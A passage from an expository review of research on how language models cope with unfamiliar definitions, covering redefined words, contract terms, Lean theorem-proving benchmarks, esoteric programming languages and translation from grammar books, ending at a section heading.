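Even this result may overstate how much voting helps. On 61 of the 229 questions, the first answer was wrong but all ten later answers were correct. That is odd, because the first answer was given with randomness off, which should produce roughly the model's most probable answer, and an answer that never appears in ten attempts is unlikely to be the most probable one. If some difference between the two runs explains those 61 questions, voting itself corrected only 26 of the 87 errors credited to it.

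Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. Wu and Xiao measured how well various warning signs separate wrong answers from right ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, stated confidence scored 0.72 on invented words but only 0.46 on redefined words, with a margin of error that includes 0.5. Disagreement among the ten answers scored 0.64 on invented words and 0.56 on redefined words.

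This contrast makes sense if the model's confidence depends on whether it has found a plausible reading. An unfamiliar string shows that something is missing, but the usual meaning of a familiar word produces a complete and sensible interpretation of the passage, so the model has no reason to report doubt.

Confidence was more informative when the prompt included the definition. Wu and Xiao also tested Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that reports its confidence with each answer. On contract questions, the score for how well that confidence flagged errors rose from 0.64 without a definition to 0.87 with a short explanation of the term. The explanation also removed about two-thirds of Jev's errors, so the remaining errors may simply have been easier to spot.

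Asking a second model gives limited protection against these errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6-astra got wrong, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were unrelated. The models come from different companies, but both have learned the usual meanings of the same English words. Some of the overlap must also come from questions that are hard for other reasons.

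The repetition and stated-confidence figures for redefined words all come from DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weaker of the two models in the table above. GPT-6-astra made fewer errors, and repetition and stated confidence could be better or worse indicators of those errors.

### A guess at the meaning is no substitute

If the model won't signal that it needs a definition, one could have it write out what it thinks each term means before it answers. Wu and Xiao tried this. They told the DeepSeek models what field each term came from, asked for an explanation, and then added that explanation to the question. For comparison, they added the definition from the source, or a short explanation that a model had written after reading the source. These are the resulting accuracies for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the made-up vocabulary, and for V4.1 Flash on glossaries from Reddit communities and the documentation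 of a cryptocurrency exchange:

| Text added to the question | Made-up vocabulary | Reddit glossaries | Exchange documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 65.7% | 67.2% |
| Definition from the source | 96.6% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Explanation based on the source | 94.9% | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| The model's own guess | 70.8% | 61.6% | 74.0% |

On the made-up vocabulary, the source definition corrected 209 wrong answers and made 6 correct ones wrong. The model's own guess at the meaning corrected 86 and made 79 wrong, so it did almost as much harm as good. Writing down a wrong meaning doesn't supply the missing fact, and it may make the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

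Some of the benefit from the real definitions could come from matching words. If the correct option shares more words with the definition than the other options do, a model can pick it without understanding the definition. Wu and Xiao looked separately at 180 questions where none of the added texts gave this clue. Accuracy on these was 61.7% with no added text, 91.1% with the source definition and 54.4% with the model's own guess, so the source definition still helped, but the guess now lowered accuracy.

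The explanations based on the source worked nearly as well as the original definitions on the made-up vocabulary, but much worse on the other two collections. On Reddit terms, they turned 58 correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 9 for the original entries. A paraphrase may therefore lose important details, a risk whenever one model call summarises a definition for another. The comparison is biased towards the original entries because the model that wrote the Reddit and exchange questions was given those entries.

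Some researchers have tried to make models rely less on training and more on the prompt by adjusting how the models choose words. One such method lowered a Qwen model's accuracy on extracts from contracts from 74.7% to 71.9%. The method probably could not supply a definition that was missing from the extracts.

### Why contract definitions fixed only half the errors

Results on real contracts were less encouraging. On 1,500 contract questions, adding the definition raised GPT-5.6-terra's accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 original errors but made 83 correct answers wrong.

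One reason is that a contract definition is often incomplete by itself. It may refer to an exhibit, a date in another clause or another defined term. In one question that Wu and Xiao reviewed, the answer depended on an exhibit redacted from the published contract, so even a model that followed the definition perfectly couldn't answer it.

Wu and Xiao had a model sort the 157 remaining errors by likely cause. It attributed 53 to the usual meaning, 39 to a defective question, 35 to a missing connection to other information, and 15 to an inadequate definition. Most of the rest were unlabelled. Nobody verified these labels, but they suggest that failure to override a familiar meaning caused only a minority of the remaining errors.

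The measured error rate also depends on which questions are chosen. Wu and Xiao had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, read 6,529 contract questions without the definitions, and ranked them from easiest to hardest by the probability it gave to the answer in the key. They then took 300 questions from each of five bands. GPT-5.6-terra got 1.0% wrong in the easiest band and 52.3% in the hardest. Taking equal numbers from each band gave the hard questions extra weight. The error rate without definitions was 21.3% in the sample, but an estimated 13.2% over the whole collection.

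This ranking can help people decide which questions to check first, since the two hardest bands held 23% of the questions and an estimated 66% of the errors. But it can't be used to flag live questions, because it requires the correct answer. It also works on ordinary words, so it detects difficulty in general, not just hidden definitions. And if the answer key is wrong, a good model will give the listed answer a low probability, which puts faulty questions in the hardest bands. Some of the errors that the definitions failed to fix may therefore be mistakes in the answer key.

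On a separate set of 671 contract questions, built more directly around the definitions, accuracy rose from 77.2% with no definition to 90.3% with an explanation based on the contract, and to 98.2% with the contract's own wording. Definitions in contracts can evidently correct nearly all errors when the answer lies in the definition. The "half" figure comes from one set of questions, many of which needed more than the definition.

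The study's main weakness is the quality of its questions. Models wrote most of the questions and the answer keys. Wu and Xiao had two other models check 20 questions from each collection against the sources. Both models supported the key for 18 of the questions on the made-up vocabulary, 13 on contracts, 5 on the exchange and 3 on Reddit, so Wu and Xiao treat the Reddit and exchange collections as exploratory.

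One of the researchers then reviewed 27 of these 80 questions and judged 14 invalid or insufficiently supported by the source. One had only the letters A, B, C and D as its options. Another treated an action as required when the contract only allowed it. The review deliberately favoured questions on which the checking models had disagreed, so its results can't be used to estimate the overall defect rate. Removing the 14 questions barely changed the rankings of difficult questions, but this offers limited reassurance because thousands of other questions have had no human review.

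It is also unclear how often hidden definitions matter in practice. Wu and Xiao added definitions to two established legal tests written for other purposes. The score changed by at most 0.3 points on finding relevant clauses in contracts, and accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points on judging whether a contract supports a given statement. Many tasks of this sort are about what a passage says, and a model can often do them without knowing exactly what a defined term covers.

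## Proving theorems from unfamiliar definitions

Faulty answer keys are less of a worry in Lean, where a computer checks every step of a proof. CL-bench also has a category of mathematical tasks, but TaoBench allows a closer comparison between unfamiliar and standard definitions. Each of its 150 exercises from Tao's *Analysis I* has a matching Mathlib version.

Taylor and colleagues gave specialised provers 128 attempts at each exercise and gave general-purpose models eight. An exercise counts as solved if Lean accepts at least one attempt, a measure called pass@128 or pass@8. They also tested the provers on Tao's version with his definitions removed from the prompt.

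| Model | Attempts | Mathlib version | Tao's version | Tao's version, definitions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% | 30.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% | 29.3% |
| The same, without written reasoning | 128 | 54.7% | 38.0% | 27.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
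| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% | – |

On average, the specialised provers scored 26 percentage points lower on Tao's version than on the Mathlib version, and the general-purpose models scored 17 points lower. GPT-5.1 solved more of Tao's exercises in eight attempts than the best prover did in 128, although it solved fewer of the Mathlib ones, so part of the gap probably comes from the provers' narrow training on Mathlib. Size also helped more with the unfamiliar definitions. The larger Goedel prover solved 18 more of Tao's exercises than the smaller one, but three more of the Mathlib ones.

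### Where the gap is largest

The gap between the Mathlib and Tao versions grows with the number of local definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 68.1% on Mathlib's version and 67.1% on Tao's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 53.4% on Mathlib's version and 6.4% on Tao's, or about two exercises per model.

The gap also depends heavily on the subject. Summed over the five prover rows in the table, the provers solved 194 fewer exercises in Tao's version. Set theory accounted for 161 of those losses, though it supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. The provers' average gap was 50 points in set theory and 8 points in the other subjects. They averaged 92% in both versions on integers and rationals, and did slightly better with Tao's definitions on the real numbers.

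Taylor and colleagues note that the gap is concentrated in chapters where the basic objects differ most from Mathlib's. If the set theory exercises also tend to need the most definitions, the collapse at ten or more definitions may be due as much to that chapter as to the number of definitions. GPT-5.1 did much better than the provers on Tao's version of the set theory exercises. It solved 41 of the 64 in Tao's version and 51 in Mathlib's, compared with 25 and 52 for the larger Goedel prover.

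Every prover scored lower in Taylor and colleagues' runs without local definitions, which suggests that the definitions help. The larger Goedel prover solved 28 fewer exercises, and nearly all of that loss must come from the 115 exercises that have local definitions to remove. The difference was small only for Kimina-Prover-8B, which solved three fewer. Taylor and colleagues nevertheless conclude from these runs that local definitions in a prompt are not inherently helpful and can be "actively harmful". They found that many of the proofs written without the definitions used Mathlib's own constructions to get around the difficult part of the exercise.

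### Backwards induction and the squeeze theorem

One exercise, backwards induction, concerns a property P of the natural numbers that holds for m whenever it holds for m + 1. The prover must show that if P holds for some number n, it holds for every m ≤ n. The larger Goedel prover proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts, but it never proved Tao's version, where the basic concepts are new to the prover.

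Tao builds the natural numbers from zero and a successor operation, written m++, which gives the next number. His definition of addition amounts to two rules:

0 + m = m

(n++) + m = (n + m)++

He then defines m ≤ n to mean that n = m + a for some natural number a. So the exercise is to show that P(m + a) implies P(m) for every a, which can be proved by induction on a. The case a = 0 needs the fact that m + 0 = m. The step from a to a++ needs the fact that m + (a++) = (m + a)++, which makes P(m + (a++)) the same as P((m + a)++). That implies P(m + a), which implies P(m) by the induction hypothesis.

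The definition includes neither fact, because its rules cover zero or a successor only on the left of the plus sign. Each fact needs its own short induction. For the first, 0 + 0 = 0 by definition, and if m + 0 = m, then (m++) + 0 = (m + 0)++ = m++. Tao proves both in his book before setting this exercise, but the prompt left them out. Mathlib contains both for its own natural numbers, along with tools that automate routine arithmetic and a ready-made version of backwards induction.

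The result was reversed for the squeeze theorem, which states that if g lies between f and h, and both f and h approach a limit L at some point, then g approaches L there too. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version twice in 128 attempts but never proved the Mathlib version.

Tao uses the usual textbook definition of a limit, in which for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that f(x) is within ε of L whenever x is within δ of the point. The proof of the theorem uses the smaller of a δ that works for f and one that works for h. Then L − ε < f(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ h(x) < L + ε, so g(x) is also within ε of L. Mathlib instead defines limits through filters, a more abstract idea that covers many kinds of limit. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the explicit definition is easier for this prover to use.

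Two successes are too few to show that. If the versions were equally hard and the prover succeeded only twice in total, both successes would fall on the same version about half the time. The contrast with backwards induction is more useful. In this exercise, Tao's limits apply to Mathlib's real numbers, so the prover can still use everything Mathlib has proved about inequalities and absolute values. In backwards induction, the numbers themselves are newly defined, so none of Mathlib's results about natural numbers apply to them directly.

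### A definition and the lemmas that make it usable

Taylor and colleagues attribute the gap to an "inability to effectively integrate and reason over unfamiliar definitions". But a prover working on Tao's version also loses much of Mathlib's automation and its lemmas, which are proved results used in other proofs. The researchers deliberately included only what Lean needs in order to read each statement, and left finding all the useful material to future work. A prover therefore often has to rebuild part of the theory before it can start on the exercise, with at most 8,192 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

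A lemma can make a definition much easier to apply. Someone who knows that the star-primes from earlier are exactly the numbers one greater than a prime can test a large number far faster than someone who knows only the definition, though both understand the definition equally well.

Mathlib's definitions have a further advantage, because contributors choose them partly to make later proofs easier. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, describe a cycle in which people write a definition, try to prove standard theorems about it, and rewrite it if the proofs become unwieldy. For example, Mathlib's definition of a matroid, a structure that generalises linear independence, includes both the independent sets and the bases (the largest independent sets). Either determines the other, but including both makes proofs easier. Tao chose many of his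 definitions to be clear to students, so some may be less convenient for a prover even when it interprets them correctly.

A fair test would vary the familiarity of the definitions and the supply of lemmas separately. That makes four conditions, and TaoBench covers two of them:

| | Lemmas and automation available | Definitions alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar definitions** | TaoBench's Mathlib version | Not tested |
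| **Unfamiliar definitions** | Not tested | Tao's version |

Researchers could fill the lower left cell by copying Mathlib's definitions and lemmas under invented names, making the automation work with the copies, and putting the statements in the prompt. If the larger Goedel prover then scored close to 73%, the missing theory would explain most of its gap, whereas a score close to 49% would mean that the unfamiliar definitions explain most of it. The ordinary Mathlib version would need irrelevant text added to its prompt to match the much longer prompt in the renamed version.

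The upper right cell is harder to fill. Researchers could forbid Mathlib's lemmas, but a prover that has memorized their proofs from training could write them out again.

### Proofs in software projects

The closest thing to this missing test is *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of 500 theorems about software from 23 public Lean projects, including verified compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. Such a project usually defines its own programming language or protocol and then proves things about it. On average, each theorem refers directly to about 12 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, and depends on 38 when indirect dependencies are included.

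The researchers wrote two prompts for each theorem. The curated prompt contained the relevant definitions and the lemmas from other files that the human proof used. The full prompt contained as much of the project as would fit, and always included the curated material. Both prompts included lemmas without their proofs. The general-purpose models had eight attempts at each theorem and could revise each attempt up to three times after seeing Lean's error messages.

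| Model | Curated prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The specialised prover that did best on TaoBench's Mathlib version did worst here. Xin and colleagues list possible reasons, including the projects' own abstractions, the long chains of dependencies and the limit of eight attempts.

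Extra material lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by only six points, even though it usually made the prompt many times longer. Xin and colleagues suggest that the rest of a project may also contain useful hints. For example, a theorem about 64-bit numbers can help a model prove the same thing for 32-bit numbers.

Since the best model failed on 59% of the theorems even with the curated prompt, Xin and colleagues conclude that finding the right material is not the only difficulty. However, both prompts left out the earlier lemmas in the theorem's own file, including any that the human proof relied on. On a separate subset of 100 theorems, adding statements of those lemmas to a full prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 41% to 65%. The definitions were the same with and without the lemmas, so missing lemmas alone accounted for 24 of its 59 failures.

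This is about as large as the provers' average gap on TaoBench, so missing lemmas plausibly explain much of that gap too. But the comparison may exaggerate the benefit of general theory. People often prove a lemma just before the theorem that needs it, so the added statements may have supplied the main steps of some proofs. Gemini 3 Pro still failed on 35 of the 100 theorems.

The error messages may support the same conclusion. For about half of the theorems Gemini 3 Pro never proved, the first error was a name Lean did not recognise. Xin and colleagues think the model had trouble recalling the project's names from the prompt. It may instead have guessed the names of lemmas it expected the project to contain, some of which may have been in the part left out.

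Theorems also became harder as more layers of definitions and lemmas lay beneath them. These are Gemini 3 Pro's scores by the length of the longest chain:

| Layers | Curated prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| 4–6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |

All three curated scores are below the overall 41.0%, so the breakdown must either omit some theorems or use different scoring. Its direction is therefore more trustworthy than its exact figures. Another analysis also found that success tended to fall as the number of layers rose. The correlation between the two was −0.36 with the full prompt (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), and still −0.21 after the researchers removed differences between projects.

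This would be expected if errors build up through layers of definitions, as when a mistake about ⊛ leads to a wrong answer about star-twins. But a theorem near the top of a large project may also need a harder argument. The length of the human proof correlated less strongly with success (−0.25), and comparing the two correlations doesn't show how much the layers would matter among equally difficult proofs.

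### Formal proofs from late 2026

Newer models have since overtaken all the models that produced these scores, and nobody seems to have published results for late-2026 models on either benchmark. The public leaderboard run by Lean is no substitute, because it is meant for problems that can be stated mostly with existing Mathlib definitions, with perhaps a page of additional setup.

Large proofs provide better evidence. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete Lean proof that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. It worked largely on its own for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude had days to build the theory it needed, while the TaoBench provers had to fit any missing theory into a single short attempt, and it built far more than the two facts about addition.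 But the proof is mostly evidence about building theory rather than working from unfamiliar definitions, since Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated using only ordinary arithmetic.

VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, concerns which polynomials a small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute. Models produced proofs of it in November 2026. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean version of Anthropic's proof has 324 files and about 73,000 lines. *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026) reports that OpenAI's separate proof has about 440,000 lines. These figures don't show whether the code defines circuits and the two classes itself or takes them from an existing library. Without knowing that, it is hard to count the proofs as evidence about unfamiliar definitions.

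They do suggest rapid progress in a field that is awkward to formalise. As recently as June, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow complained on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that he could not get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact, that swapping the yes and no answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. But that proof has to define computation in general, whereas VP and VNP concern polynomials, which are probably easier to describe in Lean.

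The clearest case is an AI-written Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom announced in 2026. The classification lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which belong to an AI-generated library called Tau Ceti. They include the 26 sporadic groups, which fit none of the regular families and most of which are not yet in Mathlib.

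An AI system can now prove a very long theorem that rests on thousands of lines of definitions from outside Mathlib. This is strong evidence against any fixed limit at around ten local definitions. It is weaker evidence about truly new concepts, because mathematicians have written about the sporadic groups for decades and the system probably learned about them in training. The system also had a large library of lemmas, so the proof doesn't show how well it would do with the definitions alone.

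A model that writes its own definitions can also make errors that Lean doesn't detect. Xena gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Taylor and colleagues encountered a worse version of this problem when they used models to extract Tao's definitions from his code. A model could replace the definition of a Cauchy sequence, one whose terms get arbitrarily close together, with "True". The code would still compile, but every sequence would count as Cauchy and the exercise could become trivial.

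The classification is less open to this sort of error. The theorem is that a particular list of groups is complete, so a wrong definition of one sporadic group would probably make it false and therefore unprovable. Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the definitions are right.

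## Learning a programming or human language from its manual

A programming language is another formal system, and its manual is in effect one long definition of what each command does. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models can write programs from such a manual. It used five esoteric languages, which people invent as puzzles or jokes and rarely use for real work. Brainfuck has only eight commands; Befunge-98 programs run across a two-dimensional grid; Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Unlambda builds everything out of functions; and a Shakespeare program reads like the script of a play.

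The benchmark has 80 problems in four tiers of difficulty, from printing "Hello World" to classic algorithms. Each prompt contained the problem and the language's manual, which was 80 to 140 lines long and included a few sample programs. A solution had to produce exactly the right output on six tests. The benchmark tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some runs, the prompt also contained three solved problems. In others, the model received the results of running its program and could revise it up to five times. The table shows the best model's score in each setting, next to the number of public GitHub repositories tagged with the language's name.

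| Language | Repositories | Manual only | Three solved problems added | Feedback from running the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 3.8% | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 6.2% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Python | 684,596 | 100% | 100% | – |

In the esoteric languages, the models solved only problems from the easiest tier. Eight attempts instead of one barely helped.

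Sharma and Chopra put the average gain from the three solved examples at 0.8 percentage points, but their table implies a gain of only about 0.3 points. Out of 2,000 attempts in each condition, the five models together solved 26 problems without the examples and 31 with them. The net gain comes entirely from GPT-5.4, which went from solving two Befunge-98 problems to seven, while the other changes cancel out.

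### Eight commands and a failed addition

A model can be given every rule of the programming language Brainfuck and still fail to write programs in it. The language's memory is a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and a pointer marks the current cell. The commands `>` and `<` move the pointer right and left, `+` and `-` add or subtract 1, `,` reads one typed character into the cell, and `.` prints the cell as a character. Anything between `[` and `]` repeats until the current cell is 0.

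One of the easy problems is to add two whole numbers. In an example that Sharma and Chopra give, a model's first attempt was:

`,>,[<+>-]<.`

This reads a character into the first cell and another into the second. It then repeatedly adds 1 to the first cell and subtracts 1 from the second until the second is empty, and prints the first. Every command is used correctly, and the loop is the standard way to add two cells. But on the input "5 7" the second character is the space. Characters are stored as code numbers, 53 for "5" and 32 for a space, so by the rules of the language the program prints character 85, which is "U". (The trace in the paper shows a different wrong character.)

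A correct program has to skip the space, turn character codes into numbers, and print 12 as a "1" followed by a "2". The six tests also include negative numbers and 999 + 1. Since 1,000 doesn't fit in a cell, the program has to store the digits separately and carry between them, whereas the whole task takes one short line in Python.

The manual was not much help either. Its sample program for adding two typed digits, as it appears in the paper, cannot print the right digit because it adds their character codes without subtracting the extra 48. A model that copied the program or relied on it to learn how Brainfuck handles numbers would fail.

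### Understanding, practice or a hard language

A score of 2.5% might mean that the models misunderstood the manual, that they had too little training on Brainfuck, or that Brainfuck is hard for anyone to write. Sharma and Chopra favour the second explanation. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain single-digit scores from leading models, because models have done well on Olympiad mathematics and open research problems, and in Rust, which is less common than Python. They concede that a causal claim would need a controlled experiment that varies how much of a made-up mini-language appears in the training data while keeping the language's complexity fixed.

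The reply doesn't really answer the objection. Olympiad problems are hard even in familiar notation, whereas adding two numbers is hard in Brainfuck because of the language. In describing the design, Sharma and Chopra themselves write that the deliberately exotic syntax matters more than the scarcity of training data. The scores also don't follow scarcity very closely. Models did best in Befunge-98, although it has fewer repositories than Whitespace, and they did better in Shakespeare, the rarest of the five languages, than in Whitespace or Unlambda.

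Whitespace may be a special case. The models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to, and the interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected it. Although the paper elsewhere describes Whitespace as ignoring visible characters, the spaces between English words would probably have broken the programs anyway. "Print Hello World" appears both among the three solved examples and among the 80 test problems. If that listing is right, a model could have scored a point in Whitespace by copying the example, but none scored one. These zero scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the manual.

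An author wrote solutions to most of the problems using the same manuals, which suggests that the manuals contain enough information to solve them. But the author could run each program and fix it, so the fair comparison is with models that can do the same.

Another way to separate understanding from practice is to have the model follow a program instead of writing one. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* supplies formal rules for a language and has the model predict whether a given program will finish or break a rule, and which rule it would break. In some versions `+` means subtraction, so a model that falls back on its training will go wrong. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) used a similar approach and found, as its title says, that models relied on their priors rather than the language's rules. This fits the results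 on redefined words from the same period, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

### Agents that can run their code

The first version of *EsoLang-Bench*, from March 2026, included two coding agents, which can edit files and run programs. The better one, OpenAI's Codex, solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems. The best scores were far higher by June, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six agents unlimited local test runs and three official submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over four of the five languages (Unlambda was left out), and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. Both solved every problem in Whitespace.

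GPT-5.4 mostly wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code, and debugged those programs instead of the Brainfuck. Opus 4.6 used the same method. On the addition problem, it first submitted 1,884 characters of Brainfuck it had written directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

When Sharma and colleagues then banned generators, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus 4.6. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as those in Python, so the benefit comes from working in a familiar language, which need not be Python.

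GPT-5.4 solved 2 of 80 Brainfuck problems from the manual, 5 with a few rounds of feedback, 29 as an agent writing Brainfuck directly, and 79 as an agent that wrote a program to generate the Brainfuck code. A generator works only if its author understands the eight commands, so misunderstanding them can't be the main cause of the low scores. The scores were low because it is hard to write thousands of symbols without a mistake in a language that has no names, functions or ordinary numbers. An abstract for *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that in-context learning mainly activates what a model learned in training and is not genuine learning. The agents do rely heavily on their training, since they use Python, but they use it to work out a language in which they could hardly write a program before.

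Weaker agents didn't find the trick, and the scores of three of them barely moved when Sharma and colleagues added written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test locally. A small Python library of ready-made parts, such as routines for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 Brainfuck problems solved to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, though Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. The library gave agents parts to build on, roughly as lemmas do for a definition in Lean, and contained no solved problems.

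Newer models exist, but GPT-5.4 already scores 99.7% on the public problems, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 private problems in November 2026.

### A new language of an ordinary kind

Brainfuck has been around since 1993, so its commands were surely in the models' training data. Cangjie, a general-purpose language from Huawei, came out only in June 2024. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that learns Cangjie while solving a problem. The agent can view the manual's table of contents, open a section, search the manual by meaning, and look up a type (the kind of data a value holds). It can also run any code and submit a solution to a set of public tests. It has 15 turns, and a separate set of private tests determines whether the final program is correct.

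Shen and colleagues compared it with simpler methods, in which the model searches the manual once, or up to five times, and then writes the program without running anything. These are the results on 155 problems adapted from a standard Python test:

| Model | No manual | One search | Up to five searches | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 40.0% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
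| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.4% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

The agent beat repeated searching by 16 to 21 points here, and by 19 to 32 points when translating programs from Java. None of the methods put the whole manual in the prompt, so the gain is over a method that supplied selected extracts. A model given the whole manual might have done better than both the agent and repeated searching.

The Qwen agent needed both to run code and to search. Removing either tool cut its score to 83 problems, one more than Qwen solved with repeated searching. Some of the benefit of running code must come from the public tests, which show whether an answer solves the particular problem as well as whether its Cangjie is correct.

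In the middle columns, one search of the Cangjie manual raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 3% to 40%, while the complete Brainfuck manual left every model at 2.5% or less. The problems differ, and the Brainfuck set includes harder ones. But both languages are rare in training data, and the obvious difference between them is that Cangjie has variables, functions and types like Java's. Its manual only has to supply new spellings and details for concepts the model has already learned. This is strong evidence that much of the difficulty of *EsoLang-Bench* comes from the languages themselves.

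### Translating from a grammar book

The best-known test for human languages is Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model has to translate between Kalamang and English using reference material in its prompt. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) explains that Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has almost no written texts but a thorough reference grammar. The model can have learned hardly any Kalamang in training, so most of what it gets right must come from the prompt.

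But a grammar book both explains rules, such as where the verb goes, and illustrates them with translated sentences. Aycock and colleagues (2024) separated the two and found that the example sentences accounted for the gains. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) goes further in its summary of this line of work, stating that the gains come only from the example sentences and that models cannot make effective use of the explanations. It also cites a study in which grammatical information did not improve translation and written reasoning made it worse.

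Research on Manchu supports the same conclusion. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) matched 26 features of Manchu grammar with passages from a short and a long grammar book, so that the prompt contained only relevant passages. The longer explanations helped slightly, and adding their example sentences helped a little more, but both effects were small compared with those of a dictionary and a separate set of translated sentences. The explanations did improve some individual translations. Because the passages were short and relevant, the models' trouble with grammar can't be due only to the length of the books. Length is still a problem in other tests, though. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) put an entire 373-page grammar of Kanuri into the prompt, which took up more than 300,000 tokens.

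If most of the benefit of a grammar book comes from its example sentences, the prompt can leave out the rest. Meng, Bateman and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Mobilizing the Archive*, automatically extracted translated sentences from grammars, dictionaries and other old documents for 20 languages. Adding these sentences to the prompt improved translation into the rare languages by 15.8 points and translation from them into widely used languages by 6.9, compared with a prompt without examples. The scores are on chrF2++, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how many short strings of characters and words a translation shares with a reference version. A smaller gain is expected when translating into a widely used language, because the model can already write it.

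These results don't rule out that a better model would use the rules. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) trains models on prompts that combine dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar extracts. According to its title, this training brings out the ability to learn from such material. Models may therefore do poorly partly because they have had little practice at using a grammar.

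### Following rules and imitating examples

Examples account for nearly all of the improvement in translation but barely help with Brainfuck. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Translations earn partial credit, so a model gains by copying the words or phrases that an example sentence often shares with the sentence to be translated. A Brainfuck program that is almost right scores zero, and a solved problem shares little with the next one.

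Translation scores are also rather insensitive to grammar. A translation with the right words in the wrong order still shares most of its short character strings with the reference, so its score drops only a little. A dictionary or a few similar sentences can raise the score a great deal, while a perfect grasp of the verb system might barely change it. So the finding that explanations don't help is partly a result of how translations are scored.

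Examples do help in programming when models have something to copy or adapt. Sharma and Chopra cite earlier work on Pyth, a language derived from Python, where examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. They attribute the gain to Python knowledge that the models could reuse.

For a new concept, though, imitating examples is a poor substitute for following the rule, because a few examples can fit several rules, as they did with ⊛. Translation benchmarks probably don't reveal this weakness, because their test sentences mostly use the ordinary constructions that a grammar book's examples are meant to illustrate.

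A fairer test of rule-following would use a language with exact rules and a single right answer, as the 2026 study of context-free grammars does. Each rule pairs a pattern in one language with its equivalent in the other. For example, a rule might pair subject–verb–object order in the first language with subject–object–verb order in the second. A program can use these rules and a word list to work out the correct translation of any sentence, and researchers can make the grammar larger or the sentences longer.

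Constructed languages have the vocabulary and quirks of a real language but no native speakers. *ConlangBench* (2026) tests models on a varied set of them. The older ones, such as Klingon, Lojban and Toki Pona, are weaker tests of learning from a prompt because their published manuals may have been in a model's training data.

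## Long documents of new rules

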